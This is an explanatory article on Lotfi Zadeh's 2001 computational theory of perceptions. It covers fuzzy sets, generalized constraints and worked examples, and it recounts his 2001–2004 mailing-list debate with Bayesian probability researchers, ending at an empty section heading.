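# Lotfi Zadeh's computational theory of perceptions: the 2001 proposal for a new direction in AI

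## What Zadeh proposed in 2001 and why

The computational theory of perceptions (CTP) is a proposal for making computers reason with the vague judgments that people express in ordinary language, such as "the traffic is heavy" or "she is young". Lotfi Zadeh (1921–2017), the Berkeley computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, presented it to AI researchers in *A New Direction in AI* (2001), in the spring issue of AI Magazine. A perception, in Zadeh's sense, is an imprecise judgment of an attribute such as age, distance or likelihood. People rely on such judgments to steer cars and cook meals, but Zadeh thought AI had no way of computing with them.

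He used that lack to explain AI's uneven record. AI had done well at problems like chess, where the rules and the position are exact, but had been slow where "the objects of computation are perceptions". His examples of what people do easily included cooking, golf, parking, city driving and giving the gist of a story. Two years earlier, *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words* (Zadeh, 1999) had listed failures more bluntly. Nobody could build a robot with the agility of an animal, automate driving in heavy traffic, translate by machine as well as a human interpreter, or write a program that summarized a nontrivial story. Models of economies left much to be desired, and machines could not compete with children at a wide range of physical and mental tasks. Few AI researchers of the time would have disputed the list, but Zadeh's diagnosis was bold because it traced failures as different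 as clumsy robots and bad translations to one missing method.

### Fuzzy sets, and words as their labels

Zadeh came to the problem from engineering. In 1961 he observed that the mathematics of systems worked well for machines but badly for economies, organisms and societies, and he called for a "mathematics of fuzzy or cloudy quantities". *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) provided the first part of that mathematics.

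An ordinary set either contains a thing or leaves it out, but many everyday classes have no such sharp boundary. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but Zadeh thought starfish and bacteria were ambiguous, and nobody can say exactly where the class of tall men begins. Things belong to a fuzzy set by degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and the set's membership function assigns each thing its degree. For the numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He granted that the choice of degrees is subjective, but the set is a precise mathematical object once they are chosen.

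Simple arithmetic then replaces the logical connectives. The degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two degrees, and "A or B" takes the larger. So a man who is tall to degree 0.7 is not tall to degree 0.3, and he is both tall and not tall to degree 0.3, where classical logic would allow only 0. The 0.7 measures how well the word "tall" fits the man's height. It is not a probability and doesn't express doubt about the height, which may already have been measured. Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

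*Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Zadeh, 1973) treated words as values of variables. Height, for instance, can be tall, not tall, very tall or quite tall, and each of these values labels a fuzzy set. The modifier "very" squares the degree of membership, so if a person of 25 is young to degree 0.8, the same person is very young to degree 0.64. Zadeh later conceded that the squaring is a convention, not a realistic model of how "very" works in a language. This approach lets people write rules in words, such as "if x is small then y is very large", and still give each rule an exact meaning. Engineers used fuzzy rules to control washing machines, vacuum cleaners and subway trains in Sendai.

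Some eminent colleagues were hostile. In 1972, Rudolf Kalman, a leading control theorist, responded to Zadeh's talk on variables whose values are words by calling fuzzification "a kind of scientific permissiveness". In 1975, William Kahan, whose office at Berkeley was a few doors from Zadeh's, called the theory "wrong, wrong, and pernicious" and could think of no problem that ordinary logic would not solve better. Zadeh reprinted both attacks in 1999 and replied that such critics did not appreciate how much people can do without measuring anything. He was therefore already using the example of a driver who parks without a ruler to defend words against numbers before AI Magazine published him on the subject.

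He gave the general method the name "computing with words". In its plainest statement, Zadeh (1996), in *Fuzzy logic = computing with words*, offered two reasons for using it. Sometimes the available information is too imprecise to justify numbers. At other times the task tolerates imprecision, and whoever exploits the tolerance gets a cheaper and more robust solution. The 1999 paper, which contains an outline of CTP, stretched the two reasons to four, each with a short name and an example:

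| Zadeh's name for the reason | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Don't know | Nobody knows the values precisely enough for numerical methods | Decisions with poorly defined probabilities |
| Don't need | The task tolerates imprecision | Parking a car |
| Can't solve | Numerical computing cannot solve the problem | Automated driving in city traffic |
| Can't define | No set of numerical criteria captures the concept | Causality |

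These reasons differ considerably in strength. The parking example shows at most that words can save effort on a problem that numbers might also solve. Zadeh also claimed that numerical computing could not handle city driving, an engineering prediction that builders of driverless cars later tested.

### From human ability to a gap in AI

Zadeh's 2001 argument starts from what people can do "without any measurements and any computations". A driver, for example, can change lanes without knowing the gap in metres or the speed of the car behind in kilometres per hour. The claim about computations is doubtful if taken literally, because the driver's brain is presumably computing something, and Zadeh himself credited the brain with a "crucial ability to manipulate perceptions".

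Zadeh thought the driver's judgments are rough because the senses and the brain can resolve only so much detail and store only so much information. He had already sketched the mechanism in the 1973 paper, where the brain keeps only the sensory data that the task requires and encodes it in labels of fuzzy sets. On this account, imprecision is partly a limitation and partly a useful simplification. A driver who registers only that the gap is "big enough" has discarded nearly everything about it except what matters for changing lanes.

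Perceptions that arise in this way have a structure that Zadeh called f-granular. A granule is a clump of values that people treat together because they are similar or hard to tell apart. Dividing ages into years gives granules with sharp edges, while dividing them into very young, young, middle-aged, old and very old gives granules that shade into each other. The "f" refers to these fuzzy boundaries. In another of Zadeh's examples, people mentally divide the body into head, neck, chest and so on without any line where the neck stops, so the length of a neck is itself a fuzzy quantity.

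Zadeh then claimed that f-granularity puts perceptions "well beyond the reach of traditional methods" built on predicate logic or probability theory. In predicate logic, the standard formal logic of properties and relations, statements are true or false, so "young" needs a cut-off, and with a cut-off at 30 a person stops being young overnight. A probability distribution can describe uncertainty about Dana's age, but "Dana is young" does not supply one, and even someone who knows her exact age can still ask how far the word applies. One of Zadeh's favourite sentences combines several of these difficulties: a significant increase in the price of oil in the near future is unlikely. "Significant" and "near" have fuzzy edges, and "unlikely" is a probability that is itself a perception. Researchers who worked with probability soon disputed the claim that their methods failed here.

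*A New Direction in AI* relies largely on pairs of sentences to contrast measurements with perceptions. "Dana is 25" reports a measurement of Dana's age, while "Dana is young" reports a perception of it. The vague sentence seems dispensable here, since a birth certificate would give the exact age. But Zadeh held that "most Swedes are blond" has no measured counterpart. A survey could produce a percentage only after someone had drawn a line between blond and light brown, and the percentage would still not settle whether it amounts to "most". Survey designers draw such lines all the time, and the results are often good enough to act on. The example shows that no single number can reproduce some kinds of information, but not how much of the information a robot or a translation program needs is of that kind.

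From this Zadeh concluded that AI needed a theory able to compute with perceptions as they are. But if people drive by perception, that shows only that driving without measurements is possible, not that a machine with range sensors and fast arithmetic has to drive the same way. Science has a long tradition of turning perceptions into measurements, and a defender of that tradition could simply recommend better sensors. Zadeh addressed this objection in *A New Direction in Systems Analysis*, a short abstract for a talk, where he claimed that in most fields of science the conversion is in many cases "infeasible, unrealistic or counterproductive". His explanation for AI's slow progress in some areas depends on that claim. It is plausible for oil prices and poorly known probabilities, where there is often nothing for a sensor to measure, but for driving it was a guess about what engineers would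 be unable to do.

### Sentences as the starting point

CTP rests on the assumption that sentences in a natural language describe perceptions, so the computer receives the sentence and never the sensory data behind it. According to the same talk abstract, perceptions become sentences, and the sentences become formal statements that Zadeh called generalized constraints. The computer reasons with these constraints, and the result goes back into words. For example, if somebody looks at Dana and reports "Dana is young", the calculation starts from that report.

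CTP differs substantially from the fuzzy logic in a washing machine or a fan. A fuzzy controller starts with a sensor reading, such as a temperature, and uses membership functions to turn that number into, for example, cold to degree 0.8 and warm to degree 0.2. CTP can start with a sentence such as "It is rather cold", without any underlying measurement, and that sentence may be all that anyone knows about the temperature.

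Representing perceptions as sentences appealed to Zadeh, who had spent decades studying the meaning of words like "tall" and "most". Language already divides things into fuzzy granules, and a great deal of human knowledge, from market forecasts to an experienced operator's advice, exists only in words. Zadeh noted in 1999 that psychologists had long studied perception, but said that linking it to computing with words was "in a different spirit". Critics would object that a sentence about a perception is different from the perception itself, and his own example of parking a car shows the problem, since drivers don't put what they perceive into sentences as they park.

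Other researchers could share his interest in perceptions without taking this step. In *Examples of Artificial Perceptions in Optical Character Recognition and Iris Recognition* (2012), a study of software for reading text and identifying eyes, the researchers took CTP to be a theory of human perceptions expressed in language and chose not to apply it. They held that learning and perception belong together in one numerical space, so they built "artificial perceptions" out of numbers and studied learning and perception together using perceptrons, simple trainable units from the early history of neural networks.

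### What the theory was for

Zadeh meant CTP for five kinds of problem that are familiar from applied mathematics but described in words. They involve functions, systems, time series, equations and probabilities.

Suppose we have only three rough rules for how Y depends on X: Y is small when X is small, large when X is medium, and small again when X is large. A cook has about this kind of knowledge of salt in soup: a pinch does little, a moderate amount does a lot, and a handful ruins it. If we had a formula, we could use calculus to find the greatest value of Y. Each rule, however, marks out only a fuzzy region of the graph, such as the one where X is medium and Y is large. Together the three regions form a hump through which the true curve must roughly pass. Zadeh called this a fuzzy graph. A sensible estimate of the maximum will be as vague as the rules, because an exact number would contain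 more information than they do.

Problems of this sort differ from playing golf and driving in city traffic. They require an analyst to answer a question from verbal evidence, so the oil price is a better example than the parked car. Zadeh accordingly described his target broadly in 2001, as real-world problems in which the information relevant to a decision is "a mixture of measurements and perceptions". He thought that many important problems in AI were of this kind and that few people had recognized it.

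Zadeh presented CTP as a complement to methods based on measurement, not a replacement for them. He described its primary objective as adding a capability to existing theories, including probability theory and decision analysis. He also saw it as a complement to qualitative reasoning, the branch of AI that predicts how physical systems behave from coarse descriptions such as "the water level is rising". Both approaches do without exact numbers, but qualitative reasoning typically uses categories with sharp boundaries. In a typical model, a quantity is rising, steady or falling, with nothing in between. Zadeh had listed qualitative process theory, a well-known form of qualitative reasoning, among methods that use granules with sharp boundaries, along with interval analysis and decision trees. He regarded this sharpness as a "major blind spot" because most human perceptions are fuzzy.

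Zadeh also acknowledged how little of the theory existed. In 1999 he described it as being in its initial stages. His 2004 sequel in AI Magazine, *Precisiated Natural Language (PNL)*, was about the part of a language whose sentences the theory can translate, and he described PNL there in the same words.

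## How the theory turns sentences into answers

Zadeh's procedure in *A New Direction in AI* starts by treating a sentence as the answer to a question. "Mary is young" can answer "How old is Mary?", and the question identifies the quantity the sentence is about, which Zadeh called the constrained variable. Here it is Mary's age. The sentence rules out some ages more strongly than others without fixing her exact age. Several sentences together may restrict a quantity that none of them mentions, and the rest of the procedure works out that restriction and expresses it in words.

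### From a sentence to a constraint

Zadeh represented the content of a sentence as a generalized constraint, "X isr R" (he pronounced "isr" as "ezar"). X is the constrained variable, R is the relation that limits it, and r specifies how R limits it. For "Mary is young", X is Mary's age and R is the fuzzy set "young".

Suppose the membership function for "young" assigns the age 25 a degree of 0.8. If we are told only that Mary is young and want to know her age, 0.8 is the possibility that she is 25. Possibility here means how well a value fits what we have been told. Unlike the probabilities of different ages, their possibilities can add up to more than 1, so 18, 19 and 20 can each have possibility 1. If we already know that Mary is 25 and want to know whether she is young, the same 0.8 is the degree to which "Mary is young" is true.

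Possibility and truth are two of the values that r can take. The table gives the main ones, with several examples from the 1999 paper by Zadeh:

| r | Type of constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| = | Equality | Dana's age is exactly 25 |
| (blank) | Possibility | Mary is young |
| v | Truth ("veristic") | John is proficient in English to degree 1, French to 0.7 and German to 0.6 |
| p | Probability | X is a, b or c with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 |
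| u | Usuality | Snow is usually white |
| rs | Random set | Probabilities attach to whole sets of values, not to single values |
| fg | Fuzzy graph | Y is small when X is small, and large when X is medium |
| ps | Rough set | A set has only an inner and an outer approximation |

The type of constraint also determines how constraints combine. If one friend calls Mary young and another calls her middle-aged, both are describing a single age, so Zadeh's rule for possibility keeps only the ages that fit both descriptions. If one friend says John speaks English and another says he speaks French, he can speak both, so the rule for truth constraints collects the languages from all the reports. The possibility rule would keep only languages common to both reports, which would leave none.

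Longer sentences take more work to translate. For "Carol lives in a small city near San Francisco", Zadeh first listed the data that would give the sentence its meaning: where people live, how small each city is, and how near each pair of cities is. X is then Carol's place of residence, and R is the overlap between the small cities and the cities near San Francisco. Zadeh called "Mary is young" shallow because its constraint takes little effort to extract, unlike the constraint in his sentence about the price of oil. He extracted the constraints himself in these examples, so they show that translations exist but leave open whether a program could find them.

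Zadeh called the set of all generalized constraints, together with the ways of combining them, the generalized constraint language. To "precisiate" a sentence is to give it an exact formal meaning. In 2001, he defined precisiated natural language (PNL) as the sentences of a natural language that can be translated into the generalized constraint language.

### From known constraints to unknown ones

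Once the sentences are constraints, the program needs rules for passing a restriction from one variable to another, a process that Zadeh called constraint propagation. The compositional rule covers the case where we know something about X and something about how X relates to Y. Take Zadeh's sentence "Chris is much taller than Mary", and suppose we also know that Mary is of medium height. How possible is it that Chris is 185 cm tall? The rule considers each height that Mary might have, as in this illustration with invented degrees:

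| Mary's height | Degree to which it is medium | Degree to which 185 cm is much taller | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 cm | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 165 cm | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 170 cm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row describes one way Chris could be 185 cm tall, and its possibility is the lower of the values for its two conditions. The rule then takes the highest of these possibilities, so the possibility that Chris is 185 cm tall is 0.8 if we consider only these heights. Repeating the calculation for every height gives a fuzzy set that describes how tall Chris may be.

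The extension principle applies when we know a constraint on one quantity and want a constraint on another that depends on the same variables. Write u for the underlying variables, f(u) for the quantity we know about and g(u) for the quantity we want. If f(u) is restricted to a fuzzy set A, then the degree of membership of any value v of the wanted quantity is

the greatest value of A(f(u)) over all u for which g(u) = v,

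where A(f(u)) is the degree to which f(u) belongs to A.

For example, we might be told that the perimeter of a rectangular room is "about 12 metres" and want to know its area. Let "about 12" have degree 1 at 12 metres and fall in a straight line to 0 at 14. Of all the rectangles with an area of 10 square metres, the square has the perimeter closest to 12, at 12.65 metres. That perimeter is "about 12" to degree 0.68, so 0.68 is the possibility that the area is 10. An area of 4 square metres has possibility 1, because a long, narrow room of that size can have a perimeter of exactly 12. The principle rates each value by its most favourable case, so it rules a value out only when every case is impossible.

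### How many Swedes are both tall and blond?

Zadeh's Swedes show the whole method at work. Most Swedes are tall, and most Swedes are blond. What fraction of Swedes are both?

The word "most" limits a proportion, so the first task is to count the members of a fuzzy set. Zadeh used the sigma count, which adds up the members' degrees of membership. A person who is tall to degree 0.6 adds 0.6 to the number of tall people. Dividing the sigma count by the size of the population gives the proportion who are tall. Here is an illustration with five invented people:

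| Person | Tall | Blond | Tall and blond (smaller degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sigma count | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Proportion | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

In the actual problem we don't have the individual degrees, only the two proportions, and these leave the overlap partly open. For any one person, the two degrees add up to the smaller plus the larger. The larger can't exceed 1, so the smaller must be at least the sum of the two degrees minus 1. Averaging over everybody gives

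proportion tall and blond ≥ proportion tall + proportion blond − 1.

For the five people, the lower bound is 0.70 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.44, and the upper bound is the smaller of the two proportions, 0.70. The true overlap is 0.56. The same reasoning works for ordinary percentages. *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (2013) paraphrases an example Zadeh gave in 1983, in which 30% of a college's students are engineers and 80% are male. Between 10% and 30% of the students must be male engineers.

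In the Swedes problem both proportions are "most", so the lower bound is most + most − 1, or 2most − 1. To calculate it, we double each proportion in the fuzzy set "most", subtract 1, and give the result the original proportion's degree. Suppose, for illustration, that "most" rises in a straight line from degree 0 at a proportion of 0.5 to degree 1 at 0.75, and stays at 1 above that. Proportions of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75 then become overlaps of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with degrees 0, 0.5 and 1. Above an overlap of 0.5, the degree of 2most − 1 stays at 1.

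The extension principle gives the same curve. Here u is the full list of everybody's degrees, f gives the two proportions and g gives the overlap. For an overlap of 0.25, the bound allows both proportions to reach 0.625 in the most favourable population. A proportion of 0.625 is "most" to degree 0.5, which matches the shortcut's result.

The result sets a lower bound on the overlap. It doesn't single out half as the likeliest value, since every overlap from 0.5 up to 1 has degree 1. If at least three quarters of Swedes are tall and at least three quarters are blond, then at least half are both, but it doesn't follow that most are. With the five people, "most are tall" holds to degree 0.8 and "most are blond" to degree 0.96, but the overlap of 0.56 counts as "most" only to degree 0.24.

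Zadeh had published this inference long before he proposed CTP. *A Computational Theory of Dispositions* (Zadeh, 1984) derives it for students who are mostly young and mostly single, and places the answer between 2most − 1 and "most". It also explains that a curve for "most" that never falls as the proportion grows already means "at least most". If a speaker uses "most" to exclude "all", the curve drops before the proportion reaches 1, and the "at least" must be explicit.

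The 1984 paper contains a different rule for sentences that form a chain. If most students are undergraduates and most undergraduates are young, the rule multiplies the two proportions, so at least most × most of the students are young. With the curve above, this product reaches degree 1 at 0.5625, slightly higher than the 0.5 for the Swedes. Logicians still work on such inferences. Novák and Murinová presented a treatment of them, *Intermediate quantifiers and their syllogisms in fuzzy natural logic*, in Prague in February 2026.

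Finally, the program has to turn the curve back into words, a step Zadeh called linguistic approximation. *On Quantified Linguistic Approximation* (2013) describes a simple version, which gives each computed proportion the quantifier that fits it to the highest degree. A proportion of 0.83 came out as "most" and 0.15 as "some". No common English word has the shape of 2most − 1. "At least about half" comes close, but it leaves out the fact that an overlap of a quarter was still possible to degree 0.5.

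### Who supplies the numbers?

The derivation is sound, but its answer depends on the curve chosen for "most". *A Symbolic Approach to Reasoning with Linguistic Quantifiers* (2013) puts "most" above 66%, on the grounds that people would reject the word for anything under about 70%. With a sharp threshold at two thirds, the argument about Swedes guarantees that at least one third of them are tall and blond. If "most" means any majority, the same argument guarantees only that some are.

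In *Zadeh's Vision of Going from Fuzzy to Computing With Words*, Kreinovich describes two ways practitioners can obtain the degree to which a word such as "small" fits a value. They can poll experts and use the fraction who call the value small, or ask a single expert for a mark from 0 to 5 and divide it by 5, so that a 3 becomes 0.6. Neither method gives very exact numbers. An expert who chooses 4 out of 5 gives a degree of 0.8, but on a scale from 0 to 4 the nearest available answer is 0.75. A finer scale doesn't help much, because people usually can't distinguish 81 from 82 out of 100. Some researchers therefore replace the single degree with a range, such as 0.80 to 0.85, or even with another fuzzy set, which makes the mathematics considerably more complicated.

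The sigma count also involves choosing whether to include low degrees of membership. Ten people who are each tall to degree 0.1 add up to one fully tall person, though most of us would say the group contains no tall people. Zadeh saw the problem in 1984 and suggested leaving out degrees below some threshold. This works, but it brings back the kind of sharp cut-off that fuzzy sets were meant to avoid.

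The interpretation of "and" can also affect the result. Taking the smaller of two degrees is one way to combine them. Another is to multiply them, and a third is to add them and subtract 1, with 0 as the minimum. For the five people, the smaller degree gives an overlap of 0.56, multiplication gives 0.52 and the third operation gives 0.46. All three are above the lower bound of 0.44, so the conclusion about the Swedes holds under each operation. Many other conclusions depend on the choice, because a calculation that combines a dozen conditions can give very different results under different operations.

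Asking experts about every combination would avoid the need to choose an operation, but there are too many combinations. Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *Fuzzy Logic Beyond Traditional "And"-Operations*, calculate that a diagnosis based on 12 quantities, each with only four values, would require more than 16 million questions. The usual alternative is to ask about a sample of combinations and look for an operation that reproduces the answers.

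The developers of MYCIN, an early medical expert system from Stanford, took this approach. According to Kreinovich, they fitted an operation to the way doctors combined evidence and hoped they had found a general description of human reasoning. When they tried the same operation in geophysics, it was not appropriate at all. *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes on fuzzy methods, attributes the failure to the different consequences of being wrong. A doctor avoids serious treatment until confident in the diagnosis and orders more tests when in doubt. But a geophysicist at an oil company will recommend exploring a doubtful site, since a few dry wells cost less than studying every area intensively or letting a competitor get there first. Kreinovich and Kosheleva add that the best operation can differ even between tasks within one field.

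This is a serious difficulty for a theory meant to capture how people reason with perceptions in general. If "and" works differently in a hospital and an oil company, the sentences alone don't determine the answer, and somebody has to calibrate the system for each new use. Kreinovich also points out that current methods turn words into numbers, process the numbers and turn the result back into words. He takes Zadeh's goal to be operating on the words directly, and judges that "we are still far from this vision".

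Finding an answer can also take a lot of computation. The Swedes problem avoids this because a short inequality replaces the search through all possible populations. In general, the extension principle requires a program to find the best case among all the values the variables could take, and a question about a large population may involve millions of variables. Zadeh acknowledged in 1999 that there were no approximate methods that could solve such problems with little computation, and that without them the computation required might be excessive for answers that were going to be imprecise anyway. He hoped that neural networks or evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, might help.

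### What the language can express

Zadeh described the generalized constraint language as maximally expressive. It can express "most" directly, which predicate logic can't do with its basic quantifiers, "all" and "some". But the language is maximally expressive only because Zadeh defined it to admit every constraint. The list of values for r in his 1999 paper ends in an ellipsis, so one can add another type of constraint whenever a sentence doesn't fit. Reasoning with a constraint is also harder than writing it down. Zadeh noted in the same paper that most of his rules covered only possibility constraints and that the other types would need further rules.

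Even so, *A New Direction in AI* names causality and randomness as concepts that PNL cannot make precise. The admission about causality is awkward, because two years earlier Zadeh had used causality to illustrate why computing needed words. In his 1984 paper, he read "overeating causes obesity" as "most of those who overeat are obese" and tested it by dividing the sigma count of people who both overeat and are obese by the sigma count of people who overeat. He added that this was only one possible interpretation and not a definition of cause. The translated sentence would be just as true if overeating had no effect on weight and some other condition produced both overeating and obesity.

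## The dispute with probability researchers, 2001 to 2004

Zadeh had argued with defenders of probability long before he proposed CTP. In his 1985 paper *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, he said it was not, because it could not express fuzzy events or fuzzy probabilities. He asked how likely it is that Mary is not very young if it is very likely that she is young. Peter Cheeseman, an AI researcher, disagreed the same year in *In Defense of Probability*. He argued that probability is enough for reasoning under uncertainty if we understand it as a degree of belief given the evidence, and that many complaints about it came from treating it only as a frequency.

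The argument resumed on the mailing list of the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) research community. Many members were Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Zadeh addressed them in *A Challenge to Bayesians*. The surviving copy of this message has no date, but its archive number points to 2000. It was probably sent that summer, because the list's index for 2000 and 2001 doesn't include it and has no entries at all between 10 June and 26 September 2000.

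Zadeh wrote that the successes of probability theory "mask a fundamental limitation", its inability to work with perceptions, and he listed problems of varying quality to prove it. In one, a hotel concierge says that the drive to the airport takes "about 20-25 minutes", and Zadeh claimed that probability theory could not answer the guest's question because the reply rests on perception. A Bayesian could use a distribution centred on 22 or 23 minutes. In harder problems, the solver had to derive a distribution from several vague statements about a function and another probability distribution.

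His remedy was to extend probability theory in three stages. The first lets probabilities, events and everything else be fuzzy, so that a "low" probability becomes a fuzzy set of numbers between 0 and 1. The second divides variables into fuzzy granules, and the third adds a way to represent natural-language sentences. Zadeh called the result perception-based probability theory and set it out in a 2002 special issue of the Journal of Statistical Planning and Inference on imprecise probabilities.

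On 27 March 2001 Zadeh posted *Robert Example* to the list. In the example, he is thinking of calling Robert at home at 6:30 pm and must choose between an ordinary call and a person-to-person call, which in those days cost more but was free if the person was out. The choice depends on the probability that Robert is home. In the simplest version, Zadeh knows only that Robert usually returns from work at about 6:00. In the second, Robert usually leaves the office at about 5:30 and usually takes about 30 minutes to get home. In the third, the journey takes longer the later he leaves. The list's index shows no reply under that heading, and the discussion Zadeh wanted came months later, in a thread about something else.

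### Laskey's objection

The thread, *Definition of a Bayesian Network*, concerned diagrams that link variables by conditional probabilities. Zadeh joined it on 27 August 2001 and described these networks as a special case of networks whose links can carry any generalized constraint. He also called probabilistic reasoning brittle. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, but if only nearly all B are C, nothing follows about how many A are C. Every penguin is a bird and nearly all birds fly, but penguins do not fly.

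Kathryn Laskey, who worked on Bayesian methods at George Mason University, was open to fuzzy systems as engineering. She wrote two days later that a student of hers had compared fuzzy rules with a Bayesian controller for a ship's autopilot and found that the fuzzy rules did better. The Bayesian controller relied on a linear approximation, so it was an optimal solution to the wrong problem. Given good evidence like this, she would advise a client to install the fuzzy system, but she would justify it by decision theory, on the grounds that it produces better results on average. She still did not know what a t-norm, an operation that can stand for "and" in fuzzy logic, meant in the world. Forecasters who assign events a probability of 70% can check whether those events happen about 70% of the time, and she knew of no equally satisfying test for a t-norm.

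On 24 September Zadeh replied that "heart disease" and "shortness of breath" are both matters of degree, so there are several ways to define having both. He argued that it was "necessary to generalize probability theory" to handle such events and sentences like the one about Robert.

Laskey replied to his message point by point on 26 September. She wrote that imprecise probabilities needed no new theory, because one can give a range or put a probability distribution over the probability itself. She agreed that standard probability does not cover events that fail the "clarity test", which requires that someone who knew all the facts could say whether the event had happened. But she didn't understand why Zadeh called "usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm" perception-based. She considered it a statement in language, "at the cognitive level and NOT at the perceptual level". By perceptual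 information she meant nerve impulses from the eye or ear, or in a machine a radar waveform or a set of pixel intensities.

Turning pixels into a sentence such as "that is a roughly circular shaped blob" takes a huge amount of processing, and Laskey expected "the big payoff" to come from learning how to do it. Once researchers understood that step, she thought, the right way to reason with the sentences would become obvious. She suspected that reasoning directly from sentences was a dead end and that t-norms were "epicycles", like the circles astronomers once added to save a mistaken model of the planets. She granted that she could be very wrong and urged anyone who disagreed to work on t-norms. She herself preferred to find out how animals process sensory information and arrive at verbal summaries, extract the principles, and build computational theories on them. She thought probability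 and decision theory would quite likely suffice for this, but that a quantum model would quite likely have to replace classical computing.

Her last objection was to the word "necessary". To justify it, Zadeh would have to show that ordinary probability and decision theory could not handle these problems, and in her view he had "come nowhere near doing this".

Zadeh replied on 30 September. He objected that a distribution over a probability must itself be known precisely, which is unrealistic, and that it makes no difference once we average over it. The first objection applies equally to a membership function, which also assigns exact numbers to something vague. The second is true for a single forecast, but not when we learn from new evidence. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias may both have a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on the next toss, but ten heads in a row should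 change our forecast much more for the second coin.

Zadeh also warned that ranges of probability tend to widen to nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1 after a few steps. Fuzzy numbers have the same problem, because a fuzzy number is in effect a stack of ranges, one for each degree of membership. Jonathan Weiss, who joined the thread the same day, described fuzzy calculation as working out a range for each degree and then stacking the results. Weiss considered natural language a separate issue from fuzziness. Given an exact distribution for the time Jane gets home and an explicit membership function for "early", someone can calculate the probability that she gets home early. Words add another layer, because speakers must first agree on roughly what "early" means.

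Zadeh conceded Laskey's point that his starting point was "not a collection of raw perceptions" but their description in a natural language. He added that probability theory cannot deal with such descriptions because it has no mechanism for understanding language. That is correct, but fuzzy set theory has no such mechanism either, and Zadeh had translated his own examples by hand. He did not address her prediction that the benefit would come from getting from sensory data to words.

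They returned to the subject in July 2003, after Zadeh wrote that in Laskey's view standard probability theory was sufficient for dealing with uncertainty and imprecision. "Excuse me?" she replied. She had declined to take that position more than once, including to his face. She claimed instead that whenever someone had shown her a problem on which another method supposedly beat decision theory, she had been able to explain the success in decision-theoretic terms or find a decision-theoretic method that did better. She proposed calling his subject "linguistic imprecision". Zadeh apologized and repeated that he dealt with descriptions of perceptions, not with perceptions themselves. He also took a more radical position than before, that probability theory should be based on fuzzy logic. A list member who signed as Konrad made a similar complaint about the name that year, writing that Zadeh's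 problem about balls in a box "really deals with the interpretation of language, not with perception".

### Two problems worked both ways

Late in 2003 Zadeh asked a critic on the list for "concrete solutions rather than general statements". In January 2004 he posted five test problems, and Jason Palmer replied with a Bayesian answer to each. Palmer called his answers simplistic but said they were enough to suggest that probabilistic answers were possible.

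In the first problem, a box contains about twenty balls, most of them black, with several times as many black balls as white. The task is to find the probability that a ball drawn at random is white. Zadeh turned each statement into an equation with fuzzy numbers. Palmer noticed that the probability depends only on the ratio of black balls to white, T. The probability of white is 1/(1 + T). For example, if the box holds exactly twenty balls and T is 3, then 5 balls are white and the probability is 0.25.

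The two methods then treat the vagueness of "several" differently. For the fuzzy solution, suppose that 3 is "several" to degree 1, and that the degree falls in a straight line to 0 at ratios of 1 and 5:

| Black balls per white ball | Probability of white | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The statement that most balls are black does not lower any of these figures if "most" has the curve from the Swedes problem, which reaches degree 1 at three quarters. For the Bayesian solution, Palmer suggested giving T a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve over positive numbers, with a mean of 3. If its standard deviation is 1, the average probability of white is 0.27, slightly above 0.25 because low ratios raise the probability more than high ratios reduce it.

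The two answers nearly agree, and both depend on how someone interprets the word "several". Zadeh needs a membership function, and Palmer needs a prior, the distribution a Bayesian assigns before seeing further evidence. Zadeh's method returns a range of probabilities with a possibility for each, while Palmer's can also average the probabilities into one number for use in a decision. This problem does not show that probability theory needs generalizing.

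In the 2004 version of the Robert problem, Robert usually leaves at about 5:30 and usually takes about thirty minutes to get home, and the question is whether he is home at about 6:15. Palmer treated the departure time and the journey time as random variables and added them to get the arrival time. If they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of, say, 12 and 9 minutes, the arrival time is normally distributed around 6:00 with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The probability that Robert has arrived by 6:15 is then about 0.84.

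But Palmer's final step was wrong. He proposed integrating over a small window around 6:15, which gives the probability that Robert arrives at about 6:15 rather than by 6:15. For a window of five minutes either side, that probability is only 0.16. The error is easy to correct, and the same approach covers the hardest version from 2001, in which each 15-minute delay in leaving adds 5 minutes to the journey. With the same standard deviations, the spread of arrival times grows to about 18 minutes and the probability of being home by 6:15 falls to 0.79.

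A fuzzy treatment of the simplest version, in which Robert usually returns at about 6:00, gives a much weaker answer. Suppose that "about 6:00" has degree 1 at 6:00 and falls steadily to 0 half an hour before and after, and that "usually" has the same curve as "most". Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event as the average degree to which it occurs. If Robert gets home at 6:00 on half of all days and just after 6:15 on the rest, the average degree to which he returns at "about 6:00" is 0.75, which counts fully as "usually". Any probability from 0.5 to 1 that he is home by 6:15 is therefore entirely possible.

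The methods differ on this problem because the Bayesian gets from "at least about half" to 0.84 by assuming a bell curve and a spread that are not in Zadeh's sentences, while the fuzzy answer doesn't go beyond those sentences. But the fuzzy answer may be too vague to act on. If a person-to-person call costs $5 and an ordinary call that somebody always answers costs $4, the person-to-person call is cheaper on average when the probability is below 0.8. A figure of 0.84 favours the ordinary call, while "at least about half" leaves the choice open. The Bayesian recommendation depends on the assumed spread, however, and the 0.79 from the third version would reverse it.

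### Degrees of truth, or chances that someone says yes

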